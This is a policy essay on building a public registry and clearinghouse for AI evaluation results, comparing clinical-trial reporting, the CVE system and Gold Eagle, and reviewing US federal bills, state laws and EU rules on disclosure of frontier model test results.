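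The latest official figure, from an internal analysis by the FDA (2026), is that 29.6% of the trials that are very likely to fall under the law and are past their deadline have no results on the site. That looks like a further improvement, but the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the FDA didn't disclose what period it examined. The three samples may not be comparable.

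FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing bad results. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* argues that deliberate concealment is uncommon and that most failures come from breakdowns in process. That may well be right, since some of the overdue trials were publicly funded, but in either case doctors lack the results when deciding what to prescribe.

Enforcement has been weak. According to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page, the agency first sends a pre-notice, which gives the sponsor a chance to comply, and may then issue a formal notice of noncompliance, a fine or both. It issued its first public notice only in 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2026). Fines can reach $10,000 a day, but *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, from RAPS,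 a society of regulatory professionals, found no record of a fine in the previous five years. The campaign group UAEM had counted just five notices by about 2024 and reported that they usually got the sponsor to comply.

In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported in November that the agency had since sent formal letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex. If notices work as well as UAEM says, the FDA could probably get many more results without fining anyone.

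The FDA doesn't publicly track which sponsors are late in reporting trial results, so the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford does. Its *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* names the sponsors of overdue trials and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. The group can do this because each registry entry is public and the law sets a due date.

Companies seem more likely to complete and publish studies that the FDA specifically asks for. According to research described in RAPS's *Study* (2026), companies had completed the follow-up studies they owed after FDA approval for nearly nine in ten drugs, and the vast majority of those results were public. One likely reason is that the FDA knows which study to expect and from whom. An AI registry could similarly list the results that each developer owes when it releases a model.

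### One model, five failure rates

Suppose a developer tests how often one model answers requests it should refuse. It uses five settings, which differ in the instructions the model gets and in how persistent the simulated attacker is. The failure rates are 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%, and the average is

$$\frac{4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12}{5} = 8\%$$

If the developer publishes only the first result, the failure rate appears to be 4%, half the average. The published figure is accurate, and an outsider who repeated that test would get about the same answer.

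With advance registration, the developer would list all five settings before running any of them, along with the model version, the test items, the grader and the due date for the results. If the developer then published only one result, anyone could see that four were missing. Nobody could work out the other four values, so the average could still be anything from 0.8% to 80.8%. But a buyer could ask for them, and would have good reason to be suspicious if the developer refused.

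The 4% might still be the most useful figure if it came from the setting customers get. In that case, the developer should name that setting as the main one in its entry, much as a drug sponsor names a main outcome. If the developer chooses after seeing all five results, outsiders can't tell whether it picked the most realistic setting or the most flattering one.

CAISI took a step in this direction when it committed to a list of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. A dated public registry entry would let outsiders check a commitment like that.

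### Why AI tests are harder to register

A drug trial is hard to hide because patients, doctors and ethics committees all know about it. Trials are also expensive, and Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimated that the main trials behind new drug approvals cost a median of $19 million. By contrast, Batzner and colleagues' estimate for repeating every test in their store of AI results works out to roughly a dollar per result, though tests of agents cost more.

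A developer could therefore run all five settings in one day, look at the results, and register only the first setting the next day. The entry would look proper. A drug company could not do this with a trial that takes three years.

Developers also test constantly. A company that ran 50 tests a day on unfinished models would create more than 18,000 entries a year, and readers would struggle to find the few that mattered. Some tests can't be planned in detail, because a tester looking for new ways to trick a model doesn't know in advance what will work.

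Registering only tests that support a public claim or a release decision would make more sense. A developer could file one standing entry, such as a promise to run version 3 of a test under the same five settings on every model it releases, with results due on release day. This would take little effort and leave much less room to choose settings afterwards. A one-year deadline like the FDA's would be almost useless, since the model may have been replaced by then.

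Sequestered tests, like those in NIST's AITE programme, are the best protection against secret practice runs, because developers can't take them in advance. When developers test their own models, a registry would have to rely partly on staff who know about earlier runs and are willing to report them.

### How a software flaw gets its number

In the 1990s, two security products could describe the same software flaw under different names, so customers couldn't tell whether they had one problem or two. Since 1999, a registry called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has given publicly disclosed flaws standard ID numbers. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a serious flaw in Log4j, which many business programs use to record events. MITRE, the non-profit that also holds airlines' confidential data, runs CVE with US government money. Hundreds of software companies and other organisations assign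 the numbers, so MITRE doesn't have to examine every flaw itself.

A CVE number identifies a software flaw but doesn't show how dangerous it is. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists every CVE entry and traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products to each, which NIST calls "enrichment". A hospital's security software can use this information to check automatically whether the hospital is exposed and how urgently it needs to act.

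Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it would help attackers, so finders normally report it in private first, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) collects reports, checks them and works with the software's maker on a fix. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* aims for the agency, the maker and the finder to publish at the same time. If the maker doesn't respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it. Finders can remain anonymous, though CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that this limits their participation in discussions of the case.

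A clearinghouse for AI results could handle newly found weaknesses in safeguards in much the same way, but it would have more trouble telling when a case was finished. A software maker can often show that a patch removes a flaw, but an AI developer that blocks one version of a trick usually can't show that it has blocked every rewording.

### The backlog since 2024

NIST began to fall behind on enriching entries in early 2024 and never caught up. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026), but new entries arrived faster. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

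On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw and began giving priority to groups such as flaws in critical software and those that attackers are known to be using. It moved the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the flaw's ID number has already provided one. That organisation is often the software's maker, so in those cases users have lost a second, independent score. An overloaded AI clearinghouse would face the same temptation to accept developers' own interpretations of their results.

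The surge has continued. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. If NIST enriched as many entries as in 2025, it would cover less than half of the new flaws. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, so it is reasonable for NIST to prioritize, but it can't know in advance which ones they will exploit. Open-source maintainers are struggling too. Some no longer accept AI-generated reports, according to *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026).

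AI evaluations could multiply in the same way, since agents can run tests as well as look for flaws. If a clearinghouse's staff could check 100 results a month and 110 arrived each month, the backlog after two years would be 240, or about ten weeks' work. If 200 arrived each month, the backlog after one year would be 1,200, a full year's work, and a model may well be obsolete before anyone checks its results.

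### One contract that everybody relied on

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run the CVE numbering scheme would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Existing entries would have survived a lapse, but new numbers could eventually have run out, and companies worldwide would have had to improvise another common way to refer to each flaw.

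Some members of CVE's board responded by setting up a foundation to make the scheme less dependent on one government. The European Union opened its own database a month later, though it had already been planning one. Security leaders at an industry conference in March 2026 were still concerned and called CVE "weirdly fragile", according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026).

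CVE's success contributed to this danger. Companies built their systems around a free public service, and few had a reason to help pay for it. A public AI clearinghouse could easily end up in the same position, especially if insurers and government buyers wrote its records into their contracts. It should have multiyear funding, preferably from more than one source, and other institutions should keep copies of its public records. But there should be only one numbering system, because competing ones would bring back the confusion that CVE was meant to end.

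Numbering records separately from analyzing them also helps. New CVE entries kept appearing in NIST's database throughout the backlog, even when nobody had analyzed them. An AI clearinghouse could similarly publish each record on arrival with a label such as "not yet checked", so that a shortage of analysts wouldn't keep results from the public.

### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered in June. It shares information about software flaws, many of them found by AI, and does not collect evaluation results for AI models.

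The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting software flaws and ranking them by importance. It is also meant to stop different groups from scanning the same software and to get fixes to the people who need them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing website Carnegie Mellon University runs for CISA.

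The government hasn't named the companies taking part in Gold Eagle, though Anthropic has said it would join. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration also didn't specify at launch which agency would run the initiative from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Gold Eagle coordinates fixes but doesn't order companies to make them.

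By August it looked more modest than the launch had suggested. CISA described it as software that takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the software helps CISA sort reports within VINCE and does not replace ordinary disclosure.

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for it because industry groups had already started similar projects. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, thought that checking reports and sending fixes to everyone affected could be very useful. But she said that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts and that the Treasury lacked the trust this team had built over decades. She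 also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target". She advised recording a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

Companies also have reason to hesitate before contributing to a voluntary clearinghouse if they can't be sure that their legal protection will last the year. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. In February, Congress had renewed the law only until 30 September 2026.

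There seem to be no published figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has received or helped to fix, so outsiders can't yet judge whether it works. It would be a poor place for AI evaluation results, because its analysts judge faulty code and its work on a flaw is largely over once users have installed a patch, whereas people may need to compare an AI score with later ones for years. The two kinds of clearinghouse could still help each other. If an AI model discovers a new flaw in a real browser during a cyber test, the tester should report the flaw through VINCE at once and send the model's score to the results clearinghouse.

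## Who should run the scheme, and should taking part be compulsory?

Gold Eagle's analysts work on faulty code, so another organization needs to hold the AI test results. Which organization holds them affects what developers will share. Pilots report mistakes to NASA that they might hide from the FAA, and an AI company is likely to be more open with a laboratory than with an agency that can fine it.

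### Five kinds of host

The table gives rough judgements about a body that would both run tests and keep the results. "Secret knowledge" means classified information about weapons and cyber attacks.

| Host | Skill | Secret knowledge | Independence | Speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency, such as NIST | Strong on measurement, short of staff | Borrowed from other agencies | Weak against ministers | Fast at tests, slow at standards | Fairly high |
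| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Growing | Limited | Fair, if the law protects its head | Slow, because companies can appeal | High if it publishes |
| Energy or security department | Strong on weapons and cyber attacks | Best | Weak against ministers | Fast in an emergency | Low outside government |
| Non-profit with public money | Strong, and can pay well | Needs staff with clearances | Depends on its funding | Fast | Has to earn it |
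| International body | Lent by its members | Poor | Strong against any one country | Slow | Varies by country |

NIST is the obvious American candidate because it already does much of this work. Companies also have less to fear from it because it cannot punish them. Its weakness is political, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and officials needed no one's permission when they reportedly told its AI centre to pause public reports in June 2026.

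A regulator can run good tests too. NHTSA both regulates cars and gives them safety ratings, but it can buy the cars it tests from dealers, whereas an AI tester often needs the developer to supply a version of its model with weaker safeguards. A developer that fears a fine can obey an order for access and still be unhelpful, for example by sending the documentation late.

The Department of Energy's laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers. They also design nuclear weapons, so they could write and check benchmark questions about weapons that NIST's staff could not. Intelligence agencies know a great deal about cyber attacks, but they have a conflict of interest. If a model finds a security flaw in a common type of phone, an agency may prefer to exploit it rather than have the manufacturer fix it.

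A non-profit is harder for a minister to silence than a government agency, provided its funding is secure. MITRE, a US non-profit, has held airlines' confidential data for years, but its government contract for assigning identifiers to software flaws nearly lapsed in 2025.

An international body would suit people who trust neither the US nor the Chinese government, but governments are unlikely to share their weapons knowledge with it. It would also be slow. The existing network of government institutes took 15 months from its first meeting to publish a list of evaluation practices. The network could more easily agree on a common record format, so that national stores can exchange results.

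Splitting the scheme among several bodies looks better than giving it to a single host. NIST's centre could run most tests, the Energy laboratories could handle the weapons-related tests, and a non-profit with a long contract could keep the results. Officials would then find it harder to suppress a bad score, because the non-profit would already have it. But splitting the work also creates a risk that no one will notice patterns across the results, as the ten disconnected systems before the Washington air collision showed, so the law would have to say who is responsible for looking for them.

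### A crash-test institute or a larger national centre

Frazier's 2023 Lawfare article proposes an AI benchmarking consortium modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded body that crash-tests cars. The consortium could be public, private or a mixture. Frazier puts more weight on its having good test facilities, expert staff and enough public trust to contradict both companies and regulators. IIHS contradicted regulators in 1975, when its tests indicated that a proposed weakening of bumper standards would eliminate the savings drivers got from the existing ones.

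Frazier suggests that if AI insurers don't fund the consortium, the largest developers could set up a trust for it, as Meta did for the board that reviews its content decisions. A trust would protect the consortium only if the developers could not take the money back and the consortium did not need to ask them for more.

Another of Frazier's options is to copy the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress's yearly budget. That looks less safe now than it did in 2023, because in 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request its next instalment and Congress cut the ceiling on its funding by nearly half. Funding from outside the yearly budget gives little protection against a president who appoints the person who requests it.

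*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes enlarging the government's own centre into "CAISI+", which would stay in the Commerce Department. CAISI+ would test models for dangerous abilities, research ways to make AI more reliable and warn the president in an emergency. Its director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call urgent meetings of senior security officials.

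FAS estimates that this would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. The centre had about $10 million a year when FAS made the estimate in 2025, while its British counterpart had started with the equivalent of $125 million. Much of the setup money would pay for a computing site secure enough to resist foreign governments, which the centre would need to hold a developer's model weights safely. The site could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced processors, because testing a model takes far less computing than training it. FAS would use the Energy Department's laboratories for less sensitive work and, at first, for classified computing.

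CAISI+ could judge a nerve agent test and reach the president within hours, but a director who depends on the president's attention has a reason not to publish results that embarrass the president. A consortium could publish more freely but might never get the classified material. The FAS proposal includes some outside checks: a review by Congress's auditor after three years and a National Academies study of the centre's technical work.

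### The bill that a House committee approved

Congress is considering a much smaller version of the FAS plan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write NIST's centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor.

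The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than a third of FAS's lowest estimate, and Congress would still have to provide the money. For 2026 it provided up to $10 million. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on expert staff. Under the bill, the centre could use special hiring powers for only 15 experts and could pay them no more than the vice president earns.

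The bill contains a weak version of both a shared benchmark and a clearinghouse. The centre would run research to "benchmark the capabilities and limitations" of AI systems over time, and would help companies and agencies exchange information about risks. The bill would not require the centre to keep a public store of results or give every frontier model the same test. Developers would take part by voluntary agreement. The centre would have no regulatory power and would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

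The terms for handling developers' information matter more than the budget. Anything a developer or outside evaluator gave the director for the centre's work would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the director could not publish it without consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate a related activity of the company that supplied it.

Another clause lets the director publish any evaluation the centre conducts. It is unclear how this clause fits with the consent rule when the centre tests an unreleased model that a developer has supplied. The score is the centre's own work, but the developer could argue that publishing it would reveal information the company had provided in confidence. A cautious director would ask for consent, which isn't needed for a Chinese model that anyone can download. The bill could therefore make permanent the current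 pattern, in which the American centre publishes weaknesses in Chinese models but not in American ones.

The bill's promise not to regulate is also broader than the protection pilots get under NASA's scheme, which excludes crimes and accidents. The bill has no exception for either. If a developer told the centre that its model could help novices make a weapon, the centre could warn the National Security Council, but no agency could use that report to order a fix. An agency that discovered the danger independently could presumably still act, since the rule covers only information the developer supplied.

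The bill also does not protect the centre from ministers. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal. Publication would be optional, so another halt like the one in June would be lawful.

### The other federal bills

The bills differ mainly in who does the checking and whether developers have a choice.

| Bill | Who does the work | Must developers take part? | What the public could see |
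|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST's centre | No | Evaluations the director chooses to publish; developers' information only with consent |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A Commerce Department centre and licensed private verifiers | In audits, yes, if they are large | Companies' own reports, and combined audit findings |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official, auditors and licensed private verifiers | Yes | Companies' risk results and redacted compliance audits |
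| Future of AI Innovation Act | NIST's centre, with testing sites shared with the Energy Department | No | Combined results without names, if the director chooses |

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft that Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would give the centre $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from large developers and verifiers. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the centre, at least twice a year. The verifiers would send their reports to the centre, which could refer problems to the attorney general and would publish only combined findings.

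The draft directs the centre to use audit reports for enforcement, but it also includes a promise not to regulate that is almost the same as the one in the AI Security and Innovation Act. A developer's lawyers could argue that this promise covers the audits. A court would probably reject that argument, since enforcement is one of the main reasons for the audits, but Congress should settle the question in the text.

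In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties for larger companies. All of them would have to publish a report with each new model, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk under their safety frameworks. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying over $1 billion of property, in one incident. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the Commerce Department, compared with 15 days in the draft.

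Large developers would also need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier to judge whether those frameworks are good enough. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

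Developers could remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether the government would see the removed parts. One clause requires developers to send officials an unredacted copy of any publication they redact, while the audit clause requires them to send the redacted report.

The bill comes closest to supplying a clearinghouse, because it would require the reports on new models to be machine-readable. But it doesn't require a common benchmark. Each developer writes the framework that determines which tests it runs, and each verifier proposes its own methods. Fathom, an advocacy group, supports this because competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. That is a good reason to keep the test out of the statute but a weaker one for having no common test, since the Commerce Department could require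 every verifier to include a short public benchmark and update it each year.

Competition could also push verifiers to be lenient, because developers would choose and pay them. To discourage this, the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous. But evidence that a model could cause a very rare disaster would come too late to prevent it.

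LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, with no action since its referral on 23 July. The group ARI thought the bill better than the June draft but still wanted major changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would make participation entirely voluntary. Companies would decide which of the information they supply is confidential, and only the centre and the company that supplied it could then see it, so even other agencies would be excluded. The director could release combined results without names, but there are so few frontier developers that those results would be either vague or easy to trace to a company. The bill's more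 useful idea is a joint programme between NIST and the Energy Department to build automated, repeatable tests, including classified ones.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went furthest towards compulsion in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. It would make developers of the models trained with the most computing power take part in an Energy Department testing programme and supply code, training data or weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Testers would get access that voluntary agreements can't guarantee. But the department would also hold some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, so it would need the kind of secure site that FAS says the government still has to build.

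None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Smalley (2026) reported in November, in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, had formed a group to promote AI safety laws. She also described the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI, so a compulsory scheme would probably require either the White House to change its position or Congress to override a veto.

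### What states and the EU already require

Large developers already have to report some of this information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply.

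| Law | What reaches government | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| California | Serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Safety frameworks; a report with each new model, with summaries of risk assessments from the largest developers; anonymous yearly summaries of incidents from 2027 |
| New York | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Safety frameworks and a yearly report from a new state office |
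| European Union | Serious incidents, and from companies that signed the code, a safety framework and a report on each model | Summaries of those documents where publication would help to reduce risk |

EU officials get the most detail about each model, but much of it is not made public. Californians can read more about a model's risks than the state government receives in confidence about the same release. Under both approaches, developers choose most of the tests and describe the results themselves, so the documents are hard to compare.

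A clearinghouse could start with the California reports, which are already public and need only a common format. For confidential reports, a federal body would need an agreement with each government that holds them. The European Commission, for instance, has a legal duty to protect companies' trade secrets and could not simply send its files to the US government.

Federal law could also reduce what the public sees. The AI Security and Innovation Act leaves existing reporting duties alone. The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Similar federal duties, also lasting three years, would replace them. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight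 of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors argue that one national standard is better than a patchwork of state rules. A company with lawyers in every state can manage differing rules, but the public also gains from a single format. Replacing state rules is worthwhile only if the national standard requires at least as much public disclosure as California's does.

### Why a developer would contribute or hold back

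Developers can benefit from a clearinghouse without contributing to it, unless it reserves its best information for contributors. For example, a warning that a rival has found a trick that defeats safeguards on several models could save a developer weeks of work and perhaps a scandal. Withholding urgent warnings from non-contributors would be dangerous, so the reward for contributing would have to be something else, such as a detailed comparison with the average of other developers.

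Concern for reputation could lead many developers to publish their results even if taking part is voluntary. Suppose five developers' models fail a safety test 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the time, and buyers know that every developer has its score. If no one publishes, buyers assume that each model fails about 6% of the time, so the developers at 2% and 4% gain by publishing. The average for the remaining three is then 8%, so the developer at 6% publishes too. That raises the average for the last two to 9%, so the developer at 8% also publishes. Only the developer at 10% stays silent, and buyers can guess that its result is the worst. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

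Buyers can't treat silence as a sign of a bad result if they don't know which models the centre has tested, because there may be no result to publish. The consent rule in the AI Security and Innovation Act would be most harmful in this situation. The centre could prevent much of that harm simply by publishing a list of every model it has tested, with "developer withheld consent" beside the missing results. The list would reveal no scores, and buyers could draw their own conclusions. Some developers might refuse to be tested on those terms, but buyers could learn that from the list too.

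The risk of lawsuits, however, may discourage developers from testing. A record that a company knew its model could help with an attack would be valuable evidence for a victim, and a court could order the company to hand over its own copy even if the record were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise against running a test whose result the company might regret having. But not testing is also risky, because a victim could argue that a careful company would have used a well-known public test. An official benchmark would strengthen that argument.

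Trade secrets are an easier problem. A company can usually keep trade secret protection for information it gives the government under a duty of confidence, but loses that protection if the information is published. Most scores reveal little about how a developer built its model. Transcripts and descriptions of safeguards reveal more, but tiered access can protect them.

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other directly. Five developers that discussed their unreleased models could easily learn about each other's launch dates and products, and a court might treat that as a step towards coordinating against customers. An agreement among them to delay any model that failed a test could be riskier, even if safety was the motive. A neutral clearinghouse reduces the danger by passing on only what other developers need to fix a weakness. A legal requirement reduces it further, because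 companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

Some developers may even want participation to be compulsory. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews. One plausible reason is that a careful developer loses less by testing if its rivals must test too. Another is that large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, although the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would exempt most small companies.

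### What a promise not to regulate is worth

Congress could reasonably promise developers that it won't use their reports against them. Officials can't act on a danger that nobody tells them about. Even under the promise, they could warn hospitals, improve the benchmark or refuse to buy the model. But some developers will report a weakness and then leave it unfixed.

Let $r_p$ be the share of serious weaknesses that developers report with the promise, and $f_p$ the share of those reports that lead to a fix. Let $r_n$ and $f_n$ be the same shares without it. The promise leads to more fixes if

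$$\frac{r_p}{r_n} > \frac{f_n}{f_p}$$

Suppose a regulator could get 90% of reported weaknesses fixed. The best available evidence on what companies do unprompted is the Belfer Center's study, which found a specific public response to only 14% of significant findings. If companies fixed only that 14%, the promise would have to multiply reporting by more than six to get as many weaknesses fixed as the regulator would. This would be impossible if developers already reported more than about a sixth of their weaknesses. If companies had also quietly fixed half of the findings that drew no visible response, the rate would be 57%, and the promise would need to raise reporting by only about 60%.

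Nobody knows the true rate, and the calculation leaves out the value of an early warning, but it shows why a permanent, unconditional promise is risky. A temporary promise would be better. It could protect a developer for 90 days after it reports a weakness, or longer if it is making progress on a fix, and regulators could use the report afterwards. The protection should never cover false reports or immediate threats to life.

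Developers need assurance that the government won't publish a working attack or a trade secret. Requiring their consent to publish a score is harder to defend, because it lets them block the results that buyers most need.

### Voluntary, compulsory or both

The case for keeping the scheme voluntary is partly practical. Existing voluntary agreements have given American testers unreleased models with reduced safeguards. A law takes years to pass, fixes definitions that may soon be out of date, and exposes the scheme to lawsuits over what the government can make a company say. Developers who help willingly can also explain odd results and suggest better ways to elicit a model's abilities.

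A voluntary scheme fails with the company that has the most to hide, because that company can leave when a result looks bad. Other developers may then wonder why they should stay. Testers also know that a company can leave, and may soften a report to keep their access. A legal duty to take part removes both the developers' option to leave and the testers' reason to soften reports.

Compulsion can backfire if the law only requires developers to report every test they run, because the easiest way to comply is to run fewer tests. The law must therefore require developers to run particular tests and report the results, which means somebody has to define the tests. This is where a government benchmark and a clearinghouse depend on each other most, because the benchmark supplies the test and the clearinghouse makes a missing result visible. The law also needs stronger enforcement than the drug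 trial rules have had.

A scheme with both compulsory and voluntary parts seems best. The law would require a short public record for each frontier model released, giving the model's version, its results on a common benchmark, the test setup and the evaluator's name. Developers could withhold dangerous details but not scores, except where a score on a weapons test would itself help an attacker. A separate voluntary channel would take reports of near misses, failed experiments and newly found tricks, with strong confidentiality and a time-limited promise not to punish those who report. Aviation works roughly this way, with compulsory accident investigations and protected reports of mistakes.

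The compulsory part should start small. An agency with 15 specially hired experts can't check hundreds of tests, and developers would soon notice if nobody read their submissions. Five or six benchmarks on cyber attacks, weapons knowledge and behaviour as an agent would be enough at first, and the testers could try to reproduce a random tenth of the results to catch mistakes and cheating.

The government could try part of this without waiting for Congress. It buys a great deal of AI, and it could refuse to buy any frontier model that lacks a public evaluation record. A developer could still decline to take part, but it would lose a large customer, and its competitors could point to the missing record.
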